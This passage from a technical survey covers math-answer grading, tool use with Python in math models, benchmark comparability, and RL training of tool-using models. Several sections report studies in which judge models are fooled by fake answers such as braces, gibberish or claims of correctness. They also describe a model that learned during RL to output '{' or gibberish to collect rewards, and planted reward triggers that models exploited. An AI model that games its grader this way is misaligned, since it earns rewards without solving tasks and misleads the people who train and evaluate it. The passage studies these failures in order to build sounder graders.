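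In the LaTeX setting, 93.0% of Math-Verify's errors came from spaces and punctuation. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it.

This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 experiment, where Math-Verify recovered hundreds of answers that string rules had missed. But Xin deliberately included many stray full stops and line breaks, which are probably less common in a model's boxed answers. The Qwen3 experiment also let Math-Verify look for LaTeX and plain expressions together. The audit's percentages help find bugs, but they don't predict how many points a model will lose on a benchmark.

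The three-step grader crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted the rest. It accepted no answers that were off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 when the reference was 10,000 or more. This is because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, as ToRA's grader also does for plain numbers. The other three graders rejected every answer that was off by one.

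### Errors that come from running code

Some of these mismatches are much more likely when a model uses an interpreter. One answer in MARIO Eval gives a coordinate as 1.4142135623730951 where the reference has √2. Python prints exactly those digits for √2, so the model very likely ran code or learned from solutions that did. A person working on paper normally leaves the root as it is, and a model imitating textbook solutions usually does too.

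ToRA-70B's answer of −2, 6 is in ascending order, as SymPy's lists of solutions often are. Python's list brackets and SymPy's notation also end up in answers when the model doesn't translate them.

String rules often reject such answers. In Xin's audit, the rules derived from DeepSeek-Math rejected 25.4% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals and 35.1% of the rewritten square roots. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected only 0.2% of the square roots but 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Changing the grader can therefore change the result of a comparison between a text-only model and one that runs code.

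The bias can also favor code. A program can find an approximate root by numerical search, and a tolerant grader will accept it even when the problem asks for an exact value. A symbolic grader may also finish a calculation that SymPy left unfinished, as probably happened with ToRA's infinite sum.

Other errors affect every model, whether or not it ran a program. A model can forget the box, add a unit, write `\dfrac` instead of `\frac`, or list a set in a different order. It can also write its answer in a different form from the reference. A rule-based grader marked two such answers wrong. In one case, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In the other, the problem asked for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners, and the model gave the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

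### Rules compared with language-model judges

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe those two cases in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They also measured how often graders make such errors on real solutions. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o mark the models' answers. Two people checked 1,000 of its verdicts, including 200 from a science dataset, and agreed with nearly all of them.

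They report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so false negatives lower it. On solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based graders had these results:

| Grader | Lowest precision | Recall on MATH | Recall on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set |
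|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (string rules) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The precision figures are reassuring about ToRA because Qwen-Math's grader credits ToRA's code as a source. Such rules can accept wrong answers, but this seems to be rare in practice. Recall is the larger problem, and it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 on a set of science questions.

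False negatives matter more as models improve, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a model solves 50 of 100 problems, the grader rejects 2.5 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 5% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model solves 95, the grader rejects 4.75 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that recall also fell for stronger models, because they solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

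A language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent with fewer fixed rules than symbolic comparison needs. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose replacing symbolic comparison with such a judge. They show cases where the graders in Lighteval and SimpleRL, two widely used frameworks, fail on unfamiliar notation and the language model does better.

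Language-model judges accept more wrong answers than rule-based graders do. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), includes a comparison on MATH-500 by Cai and colleagues. A rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Other judges do much better, as GPT-3.5 did in MARIO Eval, so the result depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

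Combining the two methods takes less compute and is usually more accurate. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid grader in which a small judge model checks only the answers that Math-Verify rejects, much as in MARIO Eval. Recall rose by about three points, but precision on Skywork-OR1 fell from about 99% to 95%, because each additional answer the judge accepts may be a false positive.

#### How to fool a judge

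A judge can also accept text that isn't an answer. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, such as a lone opening brace, gibberish, or a claim that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted brace-like symbols 44.4% of the time. It most often accepted the kind the researchers labeled "answer explanation", at 77.9%.

Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but a large judge could still be fooled. "Answer explanation" never fooled the general Qwen2.5-72B, but it fooled the mathematics version of the same size 37.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, got judges to accept single symbols and generic opening phrases. On average, these succeeded 80.6% of the time against Llama-3-70B and 14.6% against GPT-4o.

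The judges hardest to fool in Huang and colleagues' test were two versions of xVerify, a model trained to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning. None of the patterns the researchers highlight fooled either version more than 1.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that writing out reasoning makes a judge easier to fool, because a misleading phrase can steer the reasoning before the judge reaches its verdict.

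This weakness matters a great deal when the judge's verdict is used as the reward in training. It may not matter much for scoring a finished model, since a model that is trying to solve a problem is unlikely to answer with a brace.

### What grading errors do to training

When reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, every grading error trains the model in the wrong direction. The harm depends mostly on whether the errors are random.

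Let ρ⁻ be the probability that the grader rejects a correct answer and ρ⁺ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong attempt earns ρ⁺. Training compares attempts with each other, so what matters is the difference:

$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect grader has J = 1. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the rule-based grader has J ≈ 0.90 and the judge has J ≈ 0.50. If J is above zero, correct attempts receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so the model should still learn, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. At zero the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favors wrong answers.

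Experiments with random errors mostly fit this. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. When they reversed 50%, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was 0.4, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

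The formula also fails when a model can learn to cause the error. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted any response containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a grader without the fault. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the model gained too little from using it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it initially occurs.

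By this standard, some of the false positives in ToRA's rules are more dangerous than others. The tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 is hard to exploit, because a model that gets that close has usually solved most of the problem. Boxing an unevaluated expression is easy, and a model might well learn to do it during training, although none of these experiments tested whether one would.

Huang and colleagues saw a model find a shortcut without any planted trigger. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different graders and measured its average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The score rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with Math-Verify as the grader. With the hybrid grader it reached 57.3%, for about a quarter more training time, so having fewer false negatives did help.

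They then fine-tuned the small judge on 20,000 examples of good grading, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. However, training went worse with the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 steps the rewards jumped, but GPT-4o's scores for the same kind of responses did not, and they later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as `{`, or with long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Its best score before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly more than with Math-Verify alone.

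The original judge did not cause a collapse, although brace-like symbols also fooled it in 23.6% of the tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find the trick. If so, a stronger model might find it, so a judge that worked in one training run could fail in the next. With xVerify as the judge, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marking throughout.

False negatives do less damage, but they still do some. Gupta and Joshi include an audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based grader were correct. Correcting such errors during training raised the final average from 51.82% to 54.46%. Models can also learn to avoid false negatives by changing how they write. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected English responses, the model started answering in Chinese. A model that runs code could presumably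 also learn to convert SymPy's output to LaTeX before boxing it, which would raise its score without improving its mathematics.

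## ToRA as a baseline, and comparing one model with and without Python

Researchers who built rival systems soon used ToRA as a baseline, an earlier system for a new one to beat. A higher score than ToRA's doesn't by itself show that the new method is better, because the two systems usually also differ in their starting model and training data, and sometimes in the grader. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between the two systems.

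Four papers from the five months after ToRA show how much the comparisons vary. In *MathCoder*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong fine-tuned open models on GPT-4's solutions, which mixed text, code and output. In *MARIO*, Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba did much the same but wanted more written analysis around the code. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), whose first author had also worked on ToRA, introduced a 7-billion-parameter model with extensive extra training on mathematics. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA replaced GPT-4 as the teacher with Mixtral, an open model whose license allows commercial use.

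| Paper | Source of ToRA's scores | Rival's starting model | Rival's training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ToRA not included | LLaMA-2, CodeLLaMA | 80,000 |
| Liao and colleagues | copied for GSM8K and MATH, rerun on two other tests | Llemma | 26,900 (34B) or 82,000 (7B) |
| *DeepSeekMath* | published figures for GSM8K and MATH, new ones for two Chinese tests | DeepSeekMath-Base | 776,000 |
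| Toshniwal and colleagues | copied | LLaMA-2, CodeLLaMA, Mistral | 1.02 million |

ToRA itself started from LLaMA-2 and CodeLLaMA and had 69,000 training examples.

### Copied scores and new runs

The first version of *MathCoder* came out about a week after ToRA and doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues describe their 45.2% on MATH as the best result for an open model, although ToRA-Code-34B had just reached 50.8%. The two teams had probably been working at the same time. Their 34B models are unusually similar, since both started from CodeLLaMA and were trained on GPT-4's solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. But the teams prompted GPT-4 differently and each graded its own answers, so the 5.6-point difference has no single obvious cause.

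ToRA's published score comes from ToRA's own grader, so a paper that copies the score and grades its own model with another script is comparing results from two graders. To measure the effect, Toshniwal and colleagues ran their grading script on the outputs that Gou and colleagues had released, and got scores about 2–3% lower than the published ones. They suspect that ToRA's code uses rules of thumb to find answers in the wrong format, which is consistent with the code looking for an answer in four different places. Their results table gives the published scores, and they mention the lower ones only in a footnote.

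Liao and colleagues copied two scores and also ran the released ToRA models on two tests that Gou and colleagues had not used. On GaoKao2023, the set of 385 exam problems later used in MARIO Eval, Liao and colleagues' 7B model solved 38.2% and ToRA-Code-7B solved 23.9%. On OCWCourses, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, their model solved 21.7% and ToRA-Code-7B solved 4.8%.

The OCWCourses gap is suspiciously large. ToRA-Code-34B got 5.5%, while Llemma-7B, a much smaller model not fine-tuned on problems, got 7.7% from text prompts. A model that solves half of MATH should do better, so ToRA may have lost credit for the form of its answers as well as for mistakes in the science.

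*DeepSeekMath* adds scores for ToRA-34B on two Chinese tests, 41.2% on MGSM-zh and 53.4% on the other, so the team presumably ran the released model. MGSM-zh consists of GSM8K questions in Chinese. ToRA was trained on English problems, and its MGSM-zh score is about half its 80.7% on GSM8K. DeepSeek's model was trained on Chinese school problems and scored 72.0% on MGSM-zh, so its 30-point lead mostly reflects knowledge of Chinese.

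Scores for other baselines also differ between papers. GPT-4's text score on MATH is 42.5% in *MathCoder* and *MARIO* but 52.9% in *DeepSeekMath*. GPT-4 with a code interpreter scores 97.0% on GSM8K in three of the four papers and 92.9% in *MARIO*. The same score could therefore put a new system above GPT-4 in one table and below it in another.

### What a win over ToRA shows

DeepSeek's 7B model scored 57.4% on MATH with tools, 6.6 points more than ToRA's 34B model, but this doesn't show that its fine-tuning was better. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, when only prompted to write programs, DeepSeekMath-Base solved 31.4% of MATH and CodeLLaMA-34B, ToRA's starting model, solved 23.5%. DeepSeek was therefore already 7.9 points ahead before fine-tuning, and its lead shrank slightly afterward.

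*MARIO* contains an even clearer test of the starting model. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7B models on the same 28,800 solutions, and the one built on Llemma scored 44.4% on MATH while the one built on DeepSeek's model scored 56.1%. That 11.7-point difference is nearly five times their published lead of 2.4 points over ToRA-Code-7B. The lead also depended on more data. With only the 28,800 solutions, their Llemma model was about level with ToRA's 44.6%, and it reached 47.0% only after they added about 55,000 solutions to new problems.

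*OpenMathInstruct-1* has the most informative comparison, because Toshniwal and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting models as Gou and colleagues. The table gives scores on MATH, first with one attempt per problem and then with the most common answer from 50 attempts.

| Starting model | ToRA, 1 attempt | OpenMath, 1 attempt | ToRA, 50 attempts | OpenMath, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 44.6 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 55.6 |
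| CodeLLaMA-13B | 48.1 | 45.5 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 51.0 | 48.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 49.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

At every model size, ToRA scores higher than OpenMath with one attempt but lower with 50. Toshniwal and colleagues credit the reversal to the variety of their training data, which has hundreds of solutions for a typical problem. ToRA's lead with one attempt may come mostly from grading. If Toshniwal and colleagues' script takes two to three points off ToRA-Code-34B's 51.0%, the model would score between 48.0% and 49.0%, about the same as OpenMath's 48.3%.

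The comparison does show that an open teacher could nearly replace GPT-4 if it wrote far more solutions. Mixtral made 896 attempts at each MATH training problem, and OpenMath trained on about fifteen times as many examples as ToRA. Mixtral also had the human-written solutions as hints, which Gou and colleagues had given up using because GPT-4 copied them. Mixtral copied them too, so Toshniwal and colleagues replaced the intermediate results with letters. For example, "7 + 2 = 9 books" became "7 + 2 = M books", and Mixtral had to work out the 9. With the same number of attempts, the share of MATH training problems that Mixtral solved at least once rose from 80.1% to 85.9%.

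A win over ToRA therefore shows that one complete system, from starting model to grader, scored higher than another. It is weak evidence that any single part of the system caused the difference, and it can't show how much Python helps, because both systems use it.

### One model with and without Python

To measure the benefit of Python, researchers need to test the same model with and without it. Wang and colleagues trained a 34B model to write programs and predict their output, then had it solve problems with a real interpreter and again with its own predicted outputs. On MATH, it scored 45.9% with the interpreter and 16.9% without it. On GSM8K, it scored 79.9% with the interpreter and 54.1% without it.

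The made-up outputs were clearly often wrong. But the 29-point difference on MATH exaggerates the benefit of tools, because a model without an interpreter would do better to reason in text than to write a program and guess its output. The experiment also somewhat supports ToRA's choice not to train on outputs. When Wang and colleagues left outputs out of the training penalty, the average over five tests rose from 69.1% to 70.2%, though MATH fell slightly.

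Another approach is to let the model choose whether to use code. On 1,000 MATH problems that Toshniwal and colleagues set aside, their model used code for 722 and got 45.3% of them right, compared with 32.0% of the 278 it answered in text. This comparison is biased against text, because the model may have avoided code on problems where code was little use, such as geometry, its worst subject.

A cleaner design is to train one model in both formats and test it on every problem in each. DeepSeek's 7B model scored 46.8% on MATH without tools and 57.4% with them. In September 2024, Alibaba published such results for more models and tests in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The team trained models of three sizes on about 2.5 million text solutions and on tool-integrated solutions to some 395,000 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the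 models' scores with one attempt per problem.

| Test | 1.5B, text | 1.5B, tools | 7B, text | 7B, tools | 72B, text | 72B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 83.7 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| MATH | 75.8 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| GaoKao2023 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
| College Math | 47.7 | 54.8 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.1 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 49.0 | 60.6 |

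On GSM8K, scores with Python were the same or slightly lower. The 7B model lost 0.6 points, or about eight of the 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the same model gained 14 points. Averaged over seven English tests, the 7B model with Python scored 67.4%, nearly matching the 68.2% scored in text alone by the 72B model, which is about ten times larger.

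The gain was less consistent on small competition tests. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, tools raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 7 for the 1.5B model, from 5 to 6 for the 7B and from 9 to 12 for the 72B. On 40 problems from the AMC, an easier competition, the 1.5B model got 20 right with tools and 24 without. These changes are too small to support an explanation.

Tools also brought no benefit on three Chinese tests, where the average fell by 2.7 points for the 1.5B model and 0.9 for the 7B. For the 72B model, the report gives a text average of 82.7%, but the three text scores average 80.7%, so the fall is 0.8 points instead of 2.8. Yang and colleagues don't know why tools failed to help in Chinese. The training data may be one reason, since it included 500,000 Chinese text solutions but only 75,000 translated problems in the tool format. A different balance of training data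 might also change the English results, so even this design doesn't fully isolate the effect of Python.

### Why harder problems gain more

A rough model explains much of the pattern. Let u be the probability that the language model understands a problem and finds a valid method, c the probability that it gets one step of calculation right, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem in text is

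$$u \times c^n$$

With Python, the chance is u × w, where w is the probability that the model writes a working program and reads the output correctly. Python helps when w is greater than cⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 0.999 and w is 0.99. For a word problem with five steps, cⁿ is 0.995, so text is slightly better. For a competition problem with 100 steps, cⁿ is about 0.905, so Python is much better. A tool that does perfect arithmetic can therefore lower a score on GSM8K, because the model already gets almost all the sums right and a program adds new ways to fail.

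Python can also replace part of the method. One MATH problem asks for how many integers n from 1 to 1000 the decimal for n/1375 terminates. A fraction in lowest terms has a terminating decimal only if its denominator has no prime factors other than 2 and 5. Since 1375 = 5³ × 11, the 11 has to cancel, so n must be a multiple of 11, and there are 90 of those. A program can skip that reasoning and test all thousand fractions:

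```python
from fractions import Fraction
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    d = Fraction(n, 1375).denominator
    while d % 2 == 0: d //= 2
    while d % 5 == 0: d //= 5
    count += (d == 1)
print(count)
```

It prints 90. The model still needs the rule about denominators, but it doesn't have to work out what the rule implies for 1375. This kind of search should raise u as well as prevent calculation errors. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain from tools to precise calculation, but their scores can't separate the two effects.

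Some of the pattern arises because the models had more room to improve on harder benchmarks. The 7B model already solved 95.2% of GSM8K in text, so it could gain at most 4.8 points. A fairer measure is the share of text-mode failures that tools removed. For the 7B model this was about 10% on MATH and 24% on OlympiadBench, so harder problems did benefit more. For the 1.5B model it was 17% on MATH and 18% on OlympiadBench, so its larger gain on OlympiadBench was almost entirely due to having more failures to fix.

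How hard a test is also depends on the model. On MATH, Python added 10.6 points for DeepSeek's 7B model in February 2024 but only 1.6 for Alibaba's in September. Using text alone, DeepSeek's model scored 46.8% and Alibaba's scored 83.6%. Once a model can reliably do a test's calculations in text, Python helps noticeably only on harder tests.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The same has since happened on AIME. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores 94.6% without tools and 99.6% with Python, according to Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a page of collected results. The five-point gap equals one and a half problems out of 30. Python still removed more than nine-tenths of the few remaining failures. The improvement without tools is much larger than the gain from Python. Only a year earlier, Alibaba's 72B model had solved 9 of 30 AIME problems without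 tools, or 30%, though on a different year's exam.

AIME 2025 can no longer rank models that use tools. OpenAI reports scores with tools of 98.4% for o3, 99.5% for o4-mini, 97.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 98.7% for gpt-oss-20b, all within half a problem of each other. The two gpt-oss models are open, and the smaller one scored higher.

Codesota's *AIME 2025*, another page of collected results, lists a score of 92.7% for o4-mini. If this is the score without tools, Python added 6.8 points. But the entry gives only a source and the average over the two exam papers, so a reader who doesn't look further could mistake 92.7% and 99.5% for conflicting measurements of the same thing.

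Vals AI is a company that tests models. By April 2026 the best score in its *AIME* (2026) was 98.13%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT 5.2 and Muse Spark both scored 96.88%. Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but laboratories often give the model more tools than Python. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, not only mathematics. A summary of Anthropic's published results, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and page fetching as well as code execution, and the model could use up to three million tokens, so the 7.9-point gap can't measure the benefit of Python alone.

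Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another model from 2026, also has scores with and without tools. According to the notes in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model used general tools for Humanity's Last Exam but only Python for several image tests, including MathVision. The image tests therefore come closer to isolating what Python adds.

FrontierMath is a test of very difficult mathematics from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of the hardest tier, while Claude Opus 4.5 had solved below 10% in early 2026. Epoch AI ran all the models at maximum reasoning effort on its own standard scaffold (the software that prompts a model and runs its tools), which makes the comparison between models fair. Measuring the benefit of Python would require running each model again without it.

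### What a comparison has to state

Some published scores come with enough detail to interpret them. In LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, the entry for Sarvam-105B specifies that the model ran without tools, at a temperature of 1.0, with a limit of 65,536 output tokens, and that its score is an average over 64 attempts graded with Math-Verify. The entry just above it, for a model from China Telecom, lists a score of 90.0% with "Harness: Not recorded", so readers can't tell from it whether the model used Python.

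A fair comparison, whether between two systems or between two modes of one system, has to state at least the following:

- Tools allowed. Web search can find published answers as well as facts. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases of cheating.
- Number of calls. ToRA could run three programs per problem. Liao and colleagues allowed eight on MATH, and Wang and colleagues allowed 32 blocks.
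- Time limit for each program. A search that takes a minute fails if the limit is ten seconds. Of the 584 failures that Toshniwal and colleagues sorted by cause, 15 were timeouts and another 10 had reached the limit on calls.
- Token budget. Claude Opus 4.7's score on Humanity's Last Exam went from 43.0% at low reasoning effort to 55.4% at the second-highest setting, according to All Things How. That range is wider than Mythos Preview's gain from tools. Even laboratories get this detail wrong, as when a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".
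- Samples per problem, and how the final answer is chosen. On AIME 2024, Alibaba's 7B model solved 5 problems in text and 6 with tools from a single attempt. When a reward model picked the best of 256 attempts, it solved 10 and 21. Averaging over many attempts makes a score steadier, but each problem in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, which has 30, still counts for 3.3 points.
- Prompt. Yang and colleagues put worked examples in the text prompt for one test, MMLU STEM, but not in the tool prompt. The 7B model scored 71.9% in text and 70.1% with tools, and the examples may account for the difference.
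- Grader. The 2–3% that ToRA lost under NVIDIA's script is more than Alibaba's 7B model gained from Python on MATH.
- Training problems. The MATH training set contains the question about n/1375 with 1400 in place of 1375. Yang and colleagues removed such near copies from their training data, and a model that had trained on them would have an advantage.
- Version of the model, the test and the grader. ToRA-Code-34B has 50.8% on MATH in *DeepSeekMath* and 51.0% in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, because the first matches the paper and the second matches the released model.

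## Training models to use code by reinforcement learning

ToRA learned by imitating a fixed set of successful solutions, so it had little chance to discover ways of using code that were not in the set.

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and their final answers. The model attempts each problem itself, running code in an interpreter as it works, and a grader checks the final answer. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Alibaba used reinforcement learning as the last stage of training for its Qwen2.5-Math models in 2024. In spring 2025, several groups published experiments in which it was the main training method.

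### One training step

Most of these groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath*. One training step goes as follows:

1. Sample several attempts at each problem in a batch, running the model's code along the way as in ToRA's loop.
2. Grade each final answer, usually with a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 or 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
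4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. For attempt i in a group of G attempts, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation. Take the earlier problem of two consecutive integers whose product is 7,832, and suppose that four attempts give 88, −89, 86 and 89. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.87. The right attempt gets an advantage of 1.5/0.87 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.5/0.87 ≈ −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages.

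A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group are correct. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, but if 15 are correct, each of them gets 0.26. A grading error also affects the whole group. If the grader wrongly accepted 86 as well as 88, both answers would get an advantage of 1.

When a group's attempts are all right or all wrong, it provides no information about which are better. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model with a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, training broke down after about 30 steps, which they attribute partly to dividing by an unstable standard deviation. A variant called DAPO discarded the uniform groups, which made up 60.7% of the total, and raised pass@1 from 35.8% to 66.0%. Pass@16 rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%,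 so the model mostly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

For the update, let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, score each token that the model wrote in an attempt with advantage A as

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\bigr)$$

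Training maximizes the average of these scores, first over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts in the group.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further, which stops one batch from changing the model too much.

The average leaves out the interpreter's output, as ToRA's training did. Here the omission also helps to keep training stable.

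Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore penalizes a good program if the attempt later fails, and rewards a useless one if the attempt succeeds anyway.

### ReTool

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used both imitation and rewards. The ByteDance team started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba. They collected long text solutions, which human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 checked. They then automatically replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output, and discarded rewritten solutions with wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions to teach it the format, a stage known as a cold start.

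The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no bonus for code that ran. ReTool used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates the advantage with a separate model instead of a group average. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems answered correctly, averaged over 32 runs.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | not reported |
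| Text: cold start and 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Code: cold start only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Code: cold start and 400 steps of reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The cold start with code did about as well as the full text training. Reinforcement learning then added 26.1 points on the 2024 papers and 14.8 on the 2025 papers. The text version had its own cold start, so the comparison is a reasonably fair test of what code adds.

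ReTool's saving in time is smaller than its saving in steps, because the model has to wait for its programs to run. In a similar system, ToRL, a step took 118 seconds without code and 288 seconds with up to two programs per attempt. At that ratio, ReTool's 400 steps would take about as long as 980 steps of training without code.

Feng and colleagues also used ReTool to train a version of Qwen that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It reached 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, list 72.9% and 59.0% for the same starting model using text alone. They allowed longer responses, which may explain some of the difference, but there is still no sign that ReTool improved a model that could already reason at length.

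Code can help a model search as well as do arithmetic, as one of Feng and colleagues' examples shows. The problem is to find the greatest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked in text and answered 5624. Afterward, it wrote a program to search through the digits and found the correct answer, 5694.

The text solution's answer, 5624, has the required property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7. But the solution missed that replacing the 2 with 9 gives a larger number that also works, because 2 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Feng and colleagues present this as an example of laborious calculation going wrong in text, although the mistake was overlooking that replacement. The program found the larger number because it started from the highest digits and tried every case.

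### Starting without demonstrations

A cold start still gives the model solutions to copy. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, skipped it and applied GRPO directly to base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained on 28,740 competition problems, with the model making 16 attempts at each, and used a short prompt to tell it to combine reasoning with programs. Over the first 100 steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%.

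ToRL's 7B model solved 43.3% of AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. Alibaba's fine-tuned 7B model solved 26.7% with one program per problem. A model trained with the same reinforcement learning as ToRL, but without code, scored about 14 points lower than ToRL. The paper reports that ToRL-7B averaged 62.1% over five tests, 14.7 points above Alibaba's model, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%, which makes the lead 8.7 points.

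By default, ToRL ran only one program per attempt. When Xue and colleagues trained the general Qwen2.5-7B base model and allowed several programs per attempt, training became much less stable. Interpreter output often differs from the text a model was trained on, so what the model writes next can be erratic. That writing becomes part of the input for the next turn, which makes the problem worse. In one of their examples, the model wrote normally in its first turn but was writing nonsense by its fourth.

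Improbable tokens can also cause very large updates. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001 when the model sampled it and now has a probability of 0.01, so ρ is 10. If the advantage is 1, clipping limits the token's contribution to 1.2. If the advantage is −1, the formula takes the smaller of −10 and −1.2, which is −10. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the contribution of such a token when it appears in a failed attempt.

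As a remedy, SimpleTIR excludes from training every attempt that contains a void turn, which is a turn where the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Void turns are rare in successful attempts and often come just before a collapse.

| Treatment of attempts | Best score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Use every attempt | 20.8 |
| Ignore those with very improbable tokens | 23.3 |
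| Ignore those with very high values of ρ | 26.3 |
| Stop at a void turn but still penalize the attempt | 26.1 |
| Ignore those with a void turn (SimpleTIR) | 50.5 |

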